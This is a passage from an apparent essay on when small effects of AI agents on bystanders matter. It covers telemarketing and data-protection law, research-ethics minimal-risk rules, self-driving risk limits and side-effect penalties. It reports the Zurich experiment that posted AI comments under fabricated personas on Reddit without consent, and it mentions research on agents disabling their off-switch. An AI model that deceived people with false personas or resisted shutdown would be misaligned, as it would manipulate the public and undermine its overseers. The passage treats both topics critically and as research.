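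The dispute was also only about who may sue in federal court. Even the *Salcedo* panel accepted that the text appeared to break the statute. For four years, a single unlawful text in the states covered by the Eleventh Circuit was a wrong that its recipient couldn't take to federal court, much like the unpaid $1.65 in *Fisher v. Haggerty*. An operator that concluded from *Salcedo* that the text wronged nobody would have mistaken a limit on federal lawsuits for permission to send it.

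With no minimum, any effect is large enough to count, so an agent doesn't have to judge its size. But the injury in *Drazen* came from an *unwanted* text, and Pertnoy and Harrington (2023), in *Young Lawyers*, point out that parties can still argue about whether a message was unwanted. An agent can check whether someone has asked it to stop, but it can't look up whether a person who has never heard of it would mind.

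### No minimum, but some damage

European courts faced a similar question about the misuse of personal data. Austria's postal company, Österreichische Post, used an algorithm to estimate which political parties people were likely to favour. One man learned that the company had linked him with a party he wanted nothing to do with. It hadn't shared the estimate with anyone, but he said it had upset him and made him feel exposed, and he claimed €1,000 under the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR.

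In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a country may not refuse compensation for distress caused by a breach of the General Data Protection Regulation because the distress falls below some level of seriousness (case C-300/21). One reason was that judges in different countries would set the level differently, so people would get different protection under the same regulation. But a breach alone doesn't entitle anyone to compensation. The claimant also has to prove that they suffered damage and that the breach caused it.

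Although no damage is too small to count, courts don't presume that every breach causes some. One reason is that the regulation lists damage as a separate condition, which would be pointless if every breach met it automatically. Another is that compensation is meant to make up for a loss, and a court can't calculate the amount if nobody has shown a loss. Punishing the breach is up to regulators, who can impose fines without identifying anyone who was hurt.

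Later cases show how little a claimant may need to prove. In December 2023 the court ruled on a German municipality that had put people's names online for a few days. It again rejected a de minimis threshold but required proof of actual damage, "however minimal". In 2025 it accepted that annoyance can qualify, in a case where a bank had sent a message about a job applicant's salary to the wrong person. The applicant still had to show that he felt annoyed and that the bank's mistake caused it.

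The English Court of Appeal took the same approach in *Farley v Paymaster* (2025). A company that administered police pensions had posted hundreds of officers' annual statements to old addresses. The High Court threw out nearly all the claims because only 14 officers had a real prospect of showing that somebody else had opened the letter. The Court of Appeal reinstated the others. It held that misaddressing the statements could break data protection law even if nobody read them, and that no threshold of seriousness applied. However, an officer who feared that someone would misuse the data had to show that the fear was well founded and not based on a purely hypothetical risk.

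An officer who found out about the misdirected letter and reasonably worried might have a claim, while one who never found out was only exposed to a risk and would have nothing to claim for. The risk is the same in both cases, so the law here compensates the worry.

Requiring proof of damage also stops tiny claims from adding up automatically. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court refused to let a claim on behalf of more than four million iPhone users proceed under the older data protection law, because the claimant sought a uniform sum without showing what had happened to each person. The users might have received £750 each, or about £3 billion in all. Under the American statute, by contrast, a recipient is due $500 per message whether they lost five seconds or five minutes. At the wage assumed earlier, $500 is a thousand times the value of the shopkeeper's two minutes.

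Suppose the woman with the email lives in Germany and the operator broke the GDPR by collecting her address. No rule would exclude her irritation as too small, but she would have to prove it, and hardly anyone would go to court over twenty seconds. In practice, the effort of bringing a claim works as a threshold. It protects the operator but doesn't define what the operator may do. The GDPR allows some uses of data without consent, so if the operator had a lawful reason to use her address, the question of whether her irritation was too small wouldn't arise.

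An agent could check some of this in advance, such as whether an address is current or whether the agent's operator has recorded a lawful reason for using it. It couldn't check for damage, because that depends on how someone feels after the agent acts.

### A consent rule that ignores size

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act avoids these difficulties by basing its rule on the technology used. It forbids using "an artificial or prerecorded voice" in calls to mobile phones, however short or polite the call, unless the person called has given prior express consent or the call is for an emergency.

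In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which administers the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), confirmed that the act's restrictions on artificial or prerecorded voices cover voices generated by AI, so a caller who uses one needs prior express consent (FCC, 2024). Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) explains that telemarketing calls need that consent in writing, and that callers need consent even if a person on the line controls the voice. Cooley's *FCC* (2024) adds that the ruling took effect immediately because it only clarified existing rules, and that many exemptions still apply.

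Whether the rule covers the kettle call depends on the shopkeeper's phone. The statute's bans on artificial voices cover mobile numbers, residential lines, and a few special cases such as emergency lines and hospital rooms, but not ordinary business landlines. If the shop's number is a mobile, as it may well be in a one-person business, the call needs her consent. The table applies the federal rules to a few variations.

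| Call | Does the artificial-voice rule require consent? |
|---|---|
| Agent phones the shop's business landline | No |
| Agent phones the shopkeeper's mobile | Yes |
| Agent phones a woman's home landline to ask about schools | Probably not, up to three times in thirty days |
| User phones the shopkeeper's mobile in person | No |

The third row depends on an exemption for noncommercial calls to homes. Under rules that took effect in 2023, a caller could make up to three such calls to a line in any thirty days without consent, but had to offer a way to opt out. This is a rare case of a regulator specifying how many small impositions are acceptable. The limit applies to each caller separately, so thirty operators could each make three calls to the same line.

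As the table shows, the rule is also flawed as a moral guide, because the shopkeeper loses two minutes whichever phone she answers. A flat rule makes sense if artificial voices usually come with a flood of unwanted calls, as they did in 1991. It fits much less well when software makes a single call to ask a question the shopkeeper would like to answer.

Consent brings back some uncertainty. In 1992 the FCC said that people who knowingly release their phone number have in effect invited calls to it, unless they say otherwise. It isn't clear whether posting a mobile number on a shop door counts as consent. An agent can look up whether a number is a mobile and whether the operator has a record of consent, so it needs no judgment if the operator accepts only recorded consent. But if the operator also wants to rely on numbers printed on doors, somebody has to decide whether they amount to consent.

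In June 2025 the US Supreme Court held, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v McKesson*, that trial courts needn't follow the FCC's interpretation of this statute. A judge could now decide independently whether an AI voice is "artificial", though it would be strange to decide that it isn't. After its February ruling, the FCC (2024) also proposed rules for AI-generated calls that would make callers disclose their use of AI. Shankaran, the founder of CallSphere, still relies on the February ruling in a guide to the law in 2026, but calls the disclosure rule unsettled. A company blog is weak evidence about the law, but its advice to disclose, get consent and offer an opt-out on every call is at least cautious.

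Rules on unsolicited commercial email also don't depend on how long a message takes to read, but they differ on consent. In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 lets a company send advertising to strangers without asking. The company must identify itself honestly, give a postal address, and stop within ten business days of the recipient opting out. EU law generally requires consent before a company sends marketing email to an individual, with an exception for its existing customers.

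Neither rule covers the email about schools, because it doesn't advertise anything. An agent could send the same question to a million people without breaking the rules on commercial email, while a company that sends one advertisement has to include a way to opt out. If the agent's email ends with an invitation to try the service that wrote it, the American rule applies only if the email's primary purpose is commercial, which can depend on how a reasonable recipient would interpret the subject line. The agent may therefore have to predict how a stranger will read its email to know whether the deadline of ten business days applies.

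## “Minimal risk” in research on people

Unlike most judges, research ethics committees have to decide before a study begins whether its effect on people is too small to matter, and often those people have never heard of the study. The operator of an AI agent is in much the same position. In the United States, these committees are called institutional review boards, and they approve or reject research on people using a written threshold called minimal risk. Below that threshold, they can sometimes let researchers proceed without anyone's consent.

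Boards can't insist that research carry no risk. The National Academies' *Ethical Conduct of Clinical Research Involving Children* (2004) points out that such a rule would prevent much of the research that could improve children's health. This is the same paralysis problem, but this field has a written rule for dealing with it.

### What the American rule requires

Section 46.102 of the federal regulations on human research defines minimal risk, and the University of Nevada, Reno's *351. Research Risks* gives the current wording. A study poses minimal risk if "the probability and magnitude of harm or discomfort" that researchers expect from it are no greater than what people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations.

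On paper, this definition specifies all four things a usable threshold needs. Boards measure harm or discomfort, which includes a minute of certain unpleasantness as well as an unlikely injury. The limit is what people ordinarily put up with, so boards compare quantities, unlike Smith's test of whether a harm would need explaining. They consider the effects of the research by themselves, and the board makes the comparison rather than the researchers.

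National Science Foundation guidance treats the amount of risk as an expected loss and allows review boards to compare it with the expected loss from daily life or from routine physical or psychological examinations.

Being below the threshold doesn't remove the need for consent. Nevada's example of minimal risk is drawing a small amount of blood from a healthy person, and obviously a researcher may not do that to a stranger without asking. Section 46.116 sets out when a board may waive consent. In the version that the Department of Health and Human Services used until 2018, the board had to find that:

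1. the study posed no more than minimal risk;
2. waiving consent would not harm the subjects' rights or welfare;
3. researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver;
4. researchers would tell the subjects more afterwards, whenever that was appropriate.

The revised HHS rule (2018) keeps these conditions and adds one for studies that use information or samples from identifiable people. Researchers must show that they couldn't practicably use the material in a form that hides whose it is.

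The condition about rights is the hardest to apply. If people have a right to be asked, any waiver of consent seems to infringe it, and if they don't, it is unclear what the condition adds to the one about risk. A board therefore needs its own view of what people are entitled to, which it can't infer from the size of the risk.

Researchers can easily misread the condition about practicability. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) explains that the *research* must be impracticable without a waiver, and that difficulty in getting consent isn't enough. *Waiver or alteration of informed consent and HIPAA authorization*, a policy of the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC), gives an example of research that could meet this condition: a study of disease patterns that needs an extremely large sample.

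Nobody requires an agent's operator to meet these conditions, but they separate our two examples quite well. If the shop doesn't list its stock online, an agent can't ask for permission to call without calling, so the stock call would pass the practicability test. The email about schools would probably fail, because the user could post the question on a local forum instead. On the phone, the agent could also easily meet the duty to tell people more afterwards by explaining who sent it before it hangs up.

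### Whose daily life counts

The national commission that first proposed the standard compared the risks of research with those in the daily lives and routine examinations "of healthy children". *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children* traces the federal definition to this wording, but the regulations leave out "healthy children", so boards have to decide whose daily life to use for the comparison.

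If the baseline is the risk in each subject's own daily life, researchers can add the most risk to the lives of people who are already in the most danger. Binik (2017), in *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life*, gives the example of children in a war zone, who face a high risk of severe injury or death every day. A board using this baseline could approve a comparably dangerous study on them, even if it offered them no benefit, but reject the same study on children somewhere safe.

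Most institutions avoid this by using one baseline for everyone. UNMC interprets "daily life" as that of the average person in the general population, and the University of Washington calls its reading "absolute" in *minimal risk*. South Africa limits the comparison to daily life in a stable society, according to *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks*.

The same unfairness could arise with phone calls. If a shop already gets forty automated calls a day, one more is ordinary by that shop's standard, but the shopkeeper has more reason to object to it than one who gets none. Using the average shop as the baseline would protect her better, at least until so many operators were calling that the average rose too.

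An average also includes things that nobody approves of. Binik notes that many children suffer persistent bullying, which doesn't mean that researchers may do something equally unpleasant to them. Her solution is to take the baseline from children who fare well, meaning those with good health, meaningful relationships, time to play and several other goods. This rules out the war zone and the bullying, but before a board can approve even a blood test, it needs a theory of what makes a childhood go well.

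One argument for comparing research risks with those of daily life is that research replaces other risks. While a nurse is drawing a child's blood, the child isn't falling off a climbing frame, so her total risk may not increase. Binik replies that some effects outlast the procedure, as when a child takes an experimental drug and then goes cycling. The argument helps even less with inconvenience, because the shopkeeper objects precisely to the phone call replacing two other minutes of her day.

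Binik answers that people accept daily risks as a reasonable trade-off for the kind of life they want as a community. David Wendler, a bioethicist at the National Institutes of Health, doubts that this acceptance has any moral weight, because people judge risks badly. Binik thinks better information would change little. Most families who learned the true risk of driving to the grocery store would still drive there, because they need groceries.

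She is probably right about the families. But she justifies the risk by what people get in return, and a pointless study could carry the same risk as the drive. So a board that finds a study no riskier than daily life still has to ask what the risk is for, a question that a de minimis threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

Routine examinations give a much stricter limit than daily life. According to *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks*, the guidelines that American pediatricians endorse recommend only one invasive examination for healthy children, a heel prick at birth. Taken literally, the comparison with routine examinations would make an ordinary blood draw from an eleven-year-old more than minimal risk, while the comparison with daily life would allow risks as large as those of sport. Binik also considers routine examinations a poor comparison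 because doctors do them for the child's own benefit.

### How far boards agree

In *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards*, Shah, Whittle and colleagues (2004) tested whether the people who use this definition reach the same answers. Between May and August 2002, they interviewed by telephone 188 of the 224 eligible chairs of American boards that reviewed research on children. Each chair classified the same procedures, assuming that researchers would perform them on healthy eleven-year-olds purely for research.

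The risk category determines whether a board can approve a study. If a study offers the children no direct benefit, a board may approve it at minimal risk, normally with a parent's permission and the child's agreement. A study with a "minor increase" over minimal risk must meet extra conditions, and a board can't approve anything riskier. The table gives the percentage of chairs who chose each category. Some chairs answered "don't know", so some rows don't add up to 100.

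| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase | More than a minor increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blood draw | 81 | 17 | 1 |
| MRI scan without sedation | 48 | 35 | 9 |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44 | 29 | 19 |
| Allergy skin test | 23 | 43 | 27 |
| Weekly blood draw for six months | 15 | 51 | 32 |
| Electrical test of the muscles | 9 | 44 | 41 |
| Drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 7 | 30 | 59 |

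The single blood draw was the only procedure that a majority of the chairs called minimal risk. They might have disagreed about the skin test because they had different ideas of what it does to a child. That can't explain their disagreement about the drug study, because the researchers told them how likely death was and that the drug, an antibiotic, had no other ill effects. Given the same probability of death, 37 percent put the study in a category that a board could approve, and 59 percent did not.

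Shah and colleagues thought many of the chairs had overestimated this risk. They put a child's risk of dying on a single car trip across town in rush hour at about 1 in 100,000, which would make the drug no more dangerous than the drive. But their figure looks much too high. A child who made two such trips on each of 200 school days would have a 1 in 250 chance of dying in a car every year, far above the actual rate for American children. A later paper, also co-written by Wendler, puts the risk of a "riskier car trip" at about 1 in 500,000. By that estimate the drug is five times as dangerous as the drive, and the cautious chairs may have been right to rate its risk above those of daily life.

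Wendler and other researchers tried to measure children's daily risks more systematically in 2005. California Healthline's *Recent JAMA Study Looks at Risk Standards for Child Enrollees* reports that they found a risk as high as 1 in 250 of going to hospital with an injury, and that boards routinely reject experiments much safer than daily life. It also gives the *daily* risk of accidental death between the ages of 15 and 19 as 1 in 100,000, which can't be right, because it would mean that about one teenager in 270 dies in an accident each year. Wendler and his colleague Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a "de minimis" standard as one alternative to comparing research with daily life. That comparison requires somebody to know how dangerous daily life is, and even published figures can be badly wrong, so it may not be much more objective than choosing a number.

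In the same survey, the share of chairs who considered the risk minimal fell from 81 percent for one blood draw to 15 percent for weekly draws over six months. Each draw takes the same 10 millilitres, so most chairs evidently considered the whole series as well as each draw.

The chairs also judged a lumbar puncture without sedation, in which a doctor puts a needle into the lower back to collect spinal fluid. For healthy children, 18 percent put it in a category that a board could approve, and 38 percent did so for ill children who had already been through many. Shah and colleagues suspect that some chairs used the ill children's own lives as the baseline. A more innocent explanation is that a child who knows the procedure may find it less frightening. When a study is slightly above minimal risk, the rules also tell boards to consider what its subjects are used to.

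The chairs answered alone, by phone, about hypothetical studies, and a full committee might have corrected some of their answers. Most chairs said they relied on the definition a great deal, so ignoring it doesn't seem to explain their disagreement. Chairs who relied on it heavily tended to rate several procedures as riskier than the other chairs did. Chairs aged 60 or over tended to rate several procedures as less risky than chairs under 50 did, so a study's risk rating could depend partly on who chaired the committee.

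Some of this variation is deliberate. *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children* explains that the regulations intentionally let each board determine the acceptable level of risk, which respects local judgment but creates difficulties for studies that run at several hospitals. In a more recent national survey, *Challenges of Conducting Risk‐Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials*, board chairs at American medical schools and hospitals felt that additional measures would help them weigh the risks and benefits of early trials. That finding doesn't show that boards would disagree about the same study.

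### Comparing harms step by step

Boards may have as little as eight minutes for a new study, according to Rid, Emanuel and Wendler (2010), in *Evaluating the Risks of Clinical Research*. They propose that a specialist committee assess each common procedure once, so that local boards only need to check whether their own circumstances are different. The committee would take four steps:

1. List the harms that the procedure could cause.
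2. Place each harm on a scale with seven levels, from negligible (such as a bruise) to catastrophic (such as death).
3. Estimate how likely each harm is.
4. Compare each likelihood with that of an equally bad harm in an acceptable everyday activity.

One of their examples is the allergy skin test, which the chairs had disagreed about. A nurse pricks the skin with small amounts of various substances and waits to see which cause a reaction. The table shows their estimates per 100,000 people.

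| Harm from the skin test | Level | Skin test | Daily life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief pain | Negligible | about 100,000 | about 100,000 (bruise) |
| Itching for 5 to 15 minutes | Negligible | about 50,000 | about 100,000 (bruise) |
| Hives or hay fever symptoms | Small | 11 to 30 | about 22,000 (a cold) |
| Moderate or severe allergic reaction | Moderate or significant | 2 to 5 | about 70 (broken bone) or 8 (torn knee ligament) |
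| Death | Catastrophic | about 0, with one reported case | about 0.2 (riskier car trip) |

Each possible harm from the test is no more likely than a comparable harm from everyday activities, so Rid and colleagues classify the test as minimal risk. Only 23 percent of the chairs had done so. A liver biopsy, in which a doctor takes a sample of the liver through a needle, fails the same comparison because its risk of death may be as high as 40 per 100,000, or 200 times the risk from the car trip.

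The NSF's approach multiplies probability by magnitude, so a small chance of death could come out equal to a certain but trivial discomfort, as it did when we measured both in minutes of life. Comparing harms level by level avoids this problem because a board compares the risk of death only with other risks of death. Rid and colleagues also leave out likelihoods below one in a hundred million because they assume these rarely affect anyone's judgment. Their method therefore has its own de minimis threshold, and a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal toaster fire would fall below it.

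The "daily life" column describes a less ordinary day than its label suggests. The figure for broken bones comes from a surfing contest, the one for torn ligaments from a sports practice, and the one for colds from data on children. Hardly anyone surfs competitively, trains for another sport and takes a risky drive on the same day. If we used figures for someone who spends the day reading at home, the risk of a broken bone would be far lower, and the skin test might not qualify as minimal risk.

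Rid and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't determine which activities to use. They chose ones that seem acceptable even for people who get nothing out of them, such as driving to a charity event or playing in a charity basketball game. The choice is sensible, but much of the disagreement would now be about which activities to include. A committee could debate publicly whether to include surfing and settle the matter once, which is an improvement because nobody can tell why one chair calls a skin test minimal risk and another doesn't.

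There is some evidence that people can use the scale. A small group of physicians, a nurse and a philosopher placed the harms on it independently, rarely disagreed, and were typically no more than one level apart when they did. But this was part of developing the method, and it doesn't show that ordinary boards would agree as closely.

An operator could follow the same steps for a stock call, comparing the shopkeeper's two lost minutes with the calls she gets from ordinary customers. The request to hold a kettle is harder to assess because it could lose her a sale, which is an economic harm. The scale includes no examples of economic or social harm, because Rid and colleagues think the seriousness of such harms depends too much on context. An operator would have to extend the scale before using it for this request.

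Researchers usually still need participants' consent even when a study's risks compare favourably with those of daily life. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* describes one approach to studies that deliberately infect volunteers. This approach compares the studies' risks with those of walking, cooking and blood tests, but still requires informed consent.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

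In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview told its users that they had been part of an experiment without knowing it. On this Reddit forum, which had 3.8 million users (Ho, 2025), people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich had posted AI-written comments in these debates from dozens of accounts to measure whether AI could persuade people. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, reports that the researchers reviewed the comments before posting them.

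PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* puts the number of chatbot comments at more than 1,700 and reports a claim that they were three to six times more persuasive than comments written by humans. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* describes comments written as if by a rape survivor, someone who worked with trauma patients, and a Black opponent of Black Lives Matter. To make the comments more effective, the researchers also used a separate AI to infer the age, race, gender, location and political beliefs of the people they were answering from those people's posting histories.

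The obvious reason not to ask for consent is that people would probably have read a comment differently if they had known it was part of an AI experiment. The researchers also cited the importance of the subject. In a statement that Willison quotes, they apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but said that a study of this kind was crucial "even if it meant disobeying the rules".

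The moderators replied that other researchers had already studied manipulation by language models extensively without experimenting on people without their consent. They weren't against research as such. They say in Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* that they had helped more than a dozen research teams, and they describe an OpenAI study that used an offline archive of the forum as acceptable. Ho reports that Reddit called the Zurich experiment "improper and highly unethical".

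The university had approved the study in advance. After the moderators complained, it told them that the project gave important insights, that risks such as trauma were minimal, and that stopping publication would be disproportionate. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval but that the lead researcher received a warning.

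A Swiss university didn't have to follow the American rule on waivers, but the rule is useful for examining this defence. The risks may well have been minimal, since Reddit users meet persuasive strangers every day, some of whom lie about who they are, and one more such comment may be no worse than daily life. But, as with the bullying, people put up with liars on the internet because they can't get rid of them, and that doesn't give a university permission to add more.

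The claim that the waiver did not affect people's rights is harder to defend. The forum had an explicit rule against AI-generated comments, so its users had some reason to believe they were arguing with people. They also had not expected a machine to use their old posts to profile them for a psychological experiment. Reading a comment takes perhaps a minute, but the moderators objected to experimenting on people without their consent, and shorter comments would not have changed that.

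The researchers have a better case on practicability. An archive can't show whether a live exchange changes someone's mind, so the OpenAI study wasn't a complete substitute for theirs. But they could have recruited volunteers who agreed to debate strangers and knew that some of them might be software, without being told which. That would have been less realistic, because people who expect a machine may be more suspicious. Even though the risk was low, a board would still have to decide whether the extra realism justified doing the study without consent.

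The researchers disclosed the experiment afterwards by writing to the moderators, who then told everyone else. By then it was too late for anyone to refuse, but people could complain, and Reddit announced formal legal demands against the researchers. The researchers decided not to publish their results. The university's ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments begin. Moderators can't consent on behalf of 3.8 million people, just as an agent's user can't consent on behalf of a shopkeeper, but they can say no to an experiment if they are consulted before it starts.

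## Numerical limits built into machines

A self-driving car has about a tenth of a second to decide how close to pass a cyclist. That is too short to ask for the cyclist's consent, so engineers have to decide beforehand how much risk the car may impose on her. To do this, they have to express effects on other people as numbers that a machine can compute.

### How a self-driving car can compute a risk

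Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe software that does this. The final version of their paper appeared in 2023. The software plans the car's path in four steps, which it repeats ten times a second:

1. It generates many possible paths for the next few seconds and calculates the risk that each path would impose on every road user nearby.
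2. It sorts the paths by whether the car could physically follow them, whether they avoid a collision, and whether their risks stay within a limit called the maximum acceptable risk.
3. It calculates a cost for each path in the best available group.
4. It selects the path with the lowest cost, and the car follows it until the next round of planning.

A road user's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A neural network predicts where each person or vehicle will go, with a margin of uncertainty, and the planner uses these predictions to calculate how likely each is to collide with the car on its planned path.

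Geisslinger (2024) explains in the doctoral thesis *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* that harm, a number from 0 to 1, is the probability of a serious injury if the collision happens, estimated from American crash data. Harm depends largely on how much the crash would change a person's speed. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the formula gives a change of about 9.5 metres per second for the pedestrian and 0.5 for the car, so the pedestrian gets a much higher harm value. If that value were 0.2 and the chance of the collision were one in a thousand, her risk would be 0.0002.

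In normal driving, the planner adds a penalty for risk to its penalties for discomfort and lost time, so saving time can offset some extra risk. The risk penalty combines four principles because each gives odd results when used alone.

| Principle | What it counts | An odd result |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest overall risk | The average of everyone's risks | Prefers a risk of 0.5 for one person to 0.3 for each of two |
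| Equality | The average difference between people's risks | Prefers certain, maximal harm to two people to a slight risk for one |
| Maximin | The worst possible harm, however unlikely | Prefers certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 to a 50 percent chance of harm 1 for each |
| Responsibility | A discount on the risk to people who caused the danger | Treats someone fleeing an attacker into the road like a careless pedestrian |

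Averaging risk across people can also understate the danger to one of them. Suppose a path imposes a risk of 0.01 on one pedestrian. If the planner also counts nine people who face no risk, the average falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The danger to her then counts a tenth as much against the time the car would save, although her own risk is unchanged.

The maximum acceptable risk prevents some of these trades. If at least one path is within the limit, the car may not take a path that exceeds it, however much time that would save. Geisslinger gives the example of a car stuck behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. The car overtakes if there is no limit but stays behind the scooter if the limit is one in ten million, even though it has no rule about overtaking. If every path exceeds the limit, the planner considers only risk and ignores comfort and time.

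The researchers tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some based on real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimises only the car's own risk and with a baseline planner that ignores risk. The table gives the thesis's figures for total harm from all crashes. "Others" includes pedestrians and cyclists.

| Planner | Own car | Others | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
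|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Ethical | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner raised harm to its own car by 0.51 and lowered harm to others by 0.84. Harm to pedestrians and cyclists fell by more than half. But a handful of crashes could account for these differences, and the simulated road users never reacted to the car. The Technical University of Munich said when it announced the research that the software had been validated only in simulations and that road tests would follow.

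Adding a limit of one in a hundred thousand reduced total harm further, from 15.21 to 12.00, but harm rose to 12.73 with the strictest limit, one in a million. Geisslinger attributes the rise to the simulation, where slowing down or stopping can cause a crash if the car behind never brakes.

### Who chose the number

Geisslinger and colleagues didn't set a value for the limit. They wrote that it should come from a "social consensus" among all road users. A follow-up, *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023), made a first attempt to quantify an accepted risk by comparing self-driving cars with other ways of travelling and allowing for psychological effects on acceptance. In the thesis, Geisslinger tested the effects of several limits and chose the figure in the scooter example only as an illustration.

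To find weights for three of the principles, he asked people in an online survey to choose between ways of distributing risk without knowing which road user they would be. The answers of 247 participants gave a weight of 0.53 to low overall risk, 0.35 to avoiding the worst harm and 0.12 to equality. He acknowledges that the participants weren't representative. He says nobody could consent to each decision of a car that plans ten times a second, but a survey could ask people to consent to the principles behind those decisions. The consent of a cyclist who never saw the survey would still be hypothetical at most.

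Even if everyone agreed on a limit, it would be hard to compare with the regulators' one in a million, because it would apply to a single plan. In the scooter example, a plan covers two seconds, and an hour contains 1,800 two-second periods. A car that imposed a risk of one in a hundred thousand in each period would seriously injure someone about once every 56 hours. Most driving is presumably much safer, but the limit doesn't guarantee that, because it doesn't add up risks over time.

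The computed risks can also be wrong. The planner allows for uncertainty about where people will go, but not for mistakes in detecting them. Geisslinger notes that his model underestimates the probability of a collision because it assigns some probability to places where nobody could drive. Burri's dog owner example raises the same problem, although here the risk is expressed as a number that looks precise.

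Official requirements mostly concern the vehicle or the whole fleet rather than a single manoeuvre. The UN body for vehicle regulations says an automated vehicle "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk", which does not specify which risks are tolerable. Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019) derived acceptable accident rates from the risks people accept in other fields. The public may want more safety than those rates imply. According to FenderBender's *Survey Says Autonomous Cars Should Reduce Traffic Fatalities* (2018), a study found that people would accept self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones.

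The question is still unsettled. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2025*, a conference preview, announced example calculations of acceptable risk for a safety framework still under development. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can minimise risk from the perspective of any road user. It argues that a planner must switch between perspectives to drive in a socially acceptable way, but someone would still have to decide how much each perspective counts.

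### Penalising side effects

Engineers of a self-driving car know in advance that it might hit people, but designers of a more general agent can't list everything it might disturb, such as a flowerpot in its way. Several years ago, researchers looked for ways to discourage side effects, meaning changes an agent makes that are not part of its goal, without listing them. They worked with reinforcement learning, in which software learns to maximize a numerical reward.

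Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a method called attainable utility preservation. It penalises an action for changing what the agent could achieve afterwards, compared with doing nothing:

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = |*Q*₁(*s*, *a*) − *Q*₁(*s*, ∅)| + … + |*Q*ₙ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ₙ(*s*, ∅)|

Adjusted reward = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

- *s* is the current state of the world, *a* is the action the agent is considering, and ∅ is doing nothing for one step.
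- *Q*₁ to *Q*ₙ measure how well the agent could do at each of *n* auxiliary goals from then on. The designers choose these goals in addition to the real task, and they can even generate them at random.
- *R* is the reward for the real task.
- Scale(*s*) is the sum of the *Q* values after doing nothing. Dividing by it makes the size of the penalty independent of the units.
- λ, which is zero or more, sets how heavily the penalty counts.

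Suppose a delivery robot can either take a shortcut that knocks over a flowerpot or go around the pot. Its auxiliary goals are to keep the pot upright and to reach a charger. The numbers in the table are invented, except for λ, which is the researchers' default of 0.67.

| Action | Task reward | Value for pot goal | Value for charger goal | Penalty / scale | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
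| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 1 | 0 | 11 | 11/20 = 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Detour | 0.8 | 10 | 9 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 0.77 |

The robot takes the detour, but it would take the shortcut if λ were below 0.4. The formula also penalises the robot for getting closer to the charger, because it counts gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains so that an agent wouldn't benefit from avoiding shutdown, which would increase what it could achieve.

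They tested the method in small grid worlds. In one, an agent could reach its goal faster by pushing a crate into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently. Five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects like this. However, the simplest version of the agent failed a test in which it could disable its off-switch, because it looked only one step ahead and the shutdown came later.

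The weight λ was also hard to set. The agent caused side effects if λ was too low and never finished its task if λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve none of its auxiliary goals, so the penalty for finishing equaled the scale. The adjusted reward for success was therefore 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) develops this approach by adjusting λ while the system runs, with guarantees about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This removes some of the guesswork in setting λ, but somebody still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable. Even if the overall rate is low, the same few people could suffer most of these outcomes.

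For non-users, the main weakness of attainable utility preservation is that it measures what the *agent* can still do. If our robot waits for a gap in traffic on a kerb ramp, the sloped part of the pavement that lets wheelchairs reach the road, it could block a woman in a wheelchair who is trying to leave the road. The robot can roll away at any time, so its own abilities hardly change and the penalty is close to zero. The formula therefore wouldn't protect her, although it would protect the flowerpot.

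*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by counting what happens to others. The agent maximises its own reward, multiplied by α₁, plus the reward that others can expect in future, multiplied by α₂. Suppose waiting beside the ramp delays the robot by 4 seconds, while waiting on it delays the woman by 60. If each lost second counts as −1 and α₁ is 1, the robot keeps the ramp clear whenever 60α₂ is greater than 4, which means whenever it gives her time more than a fifteenth of the weight it gives its own.

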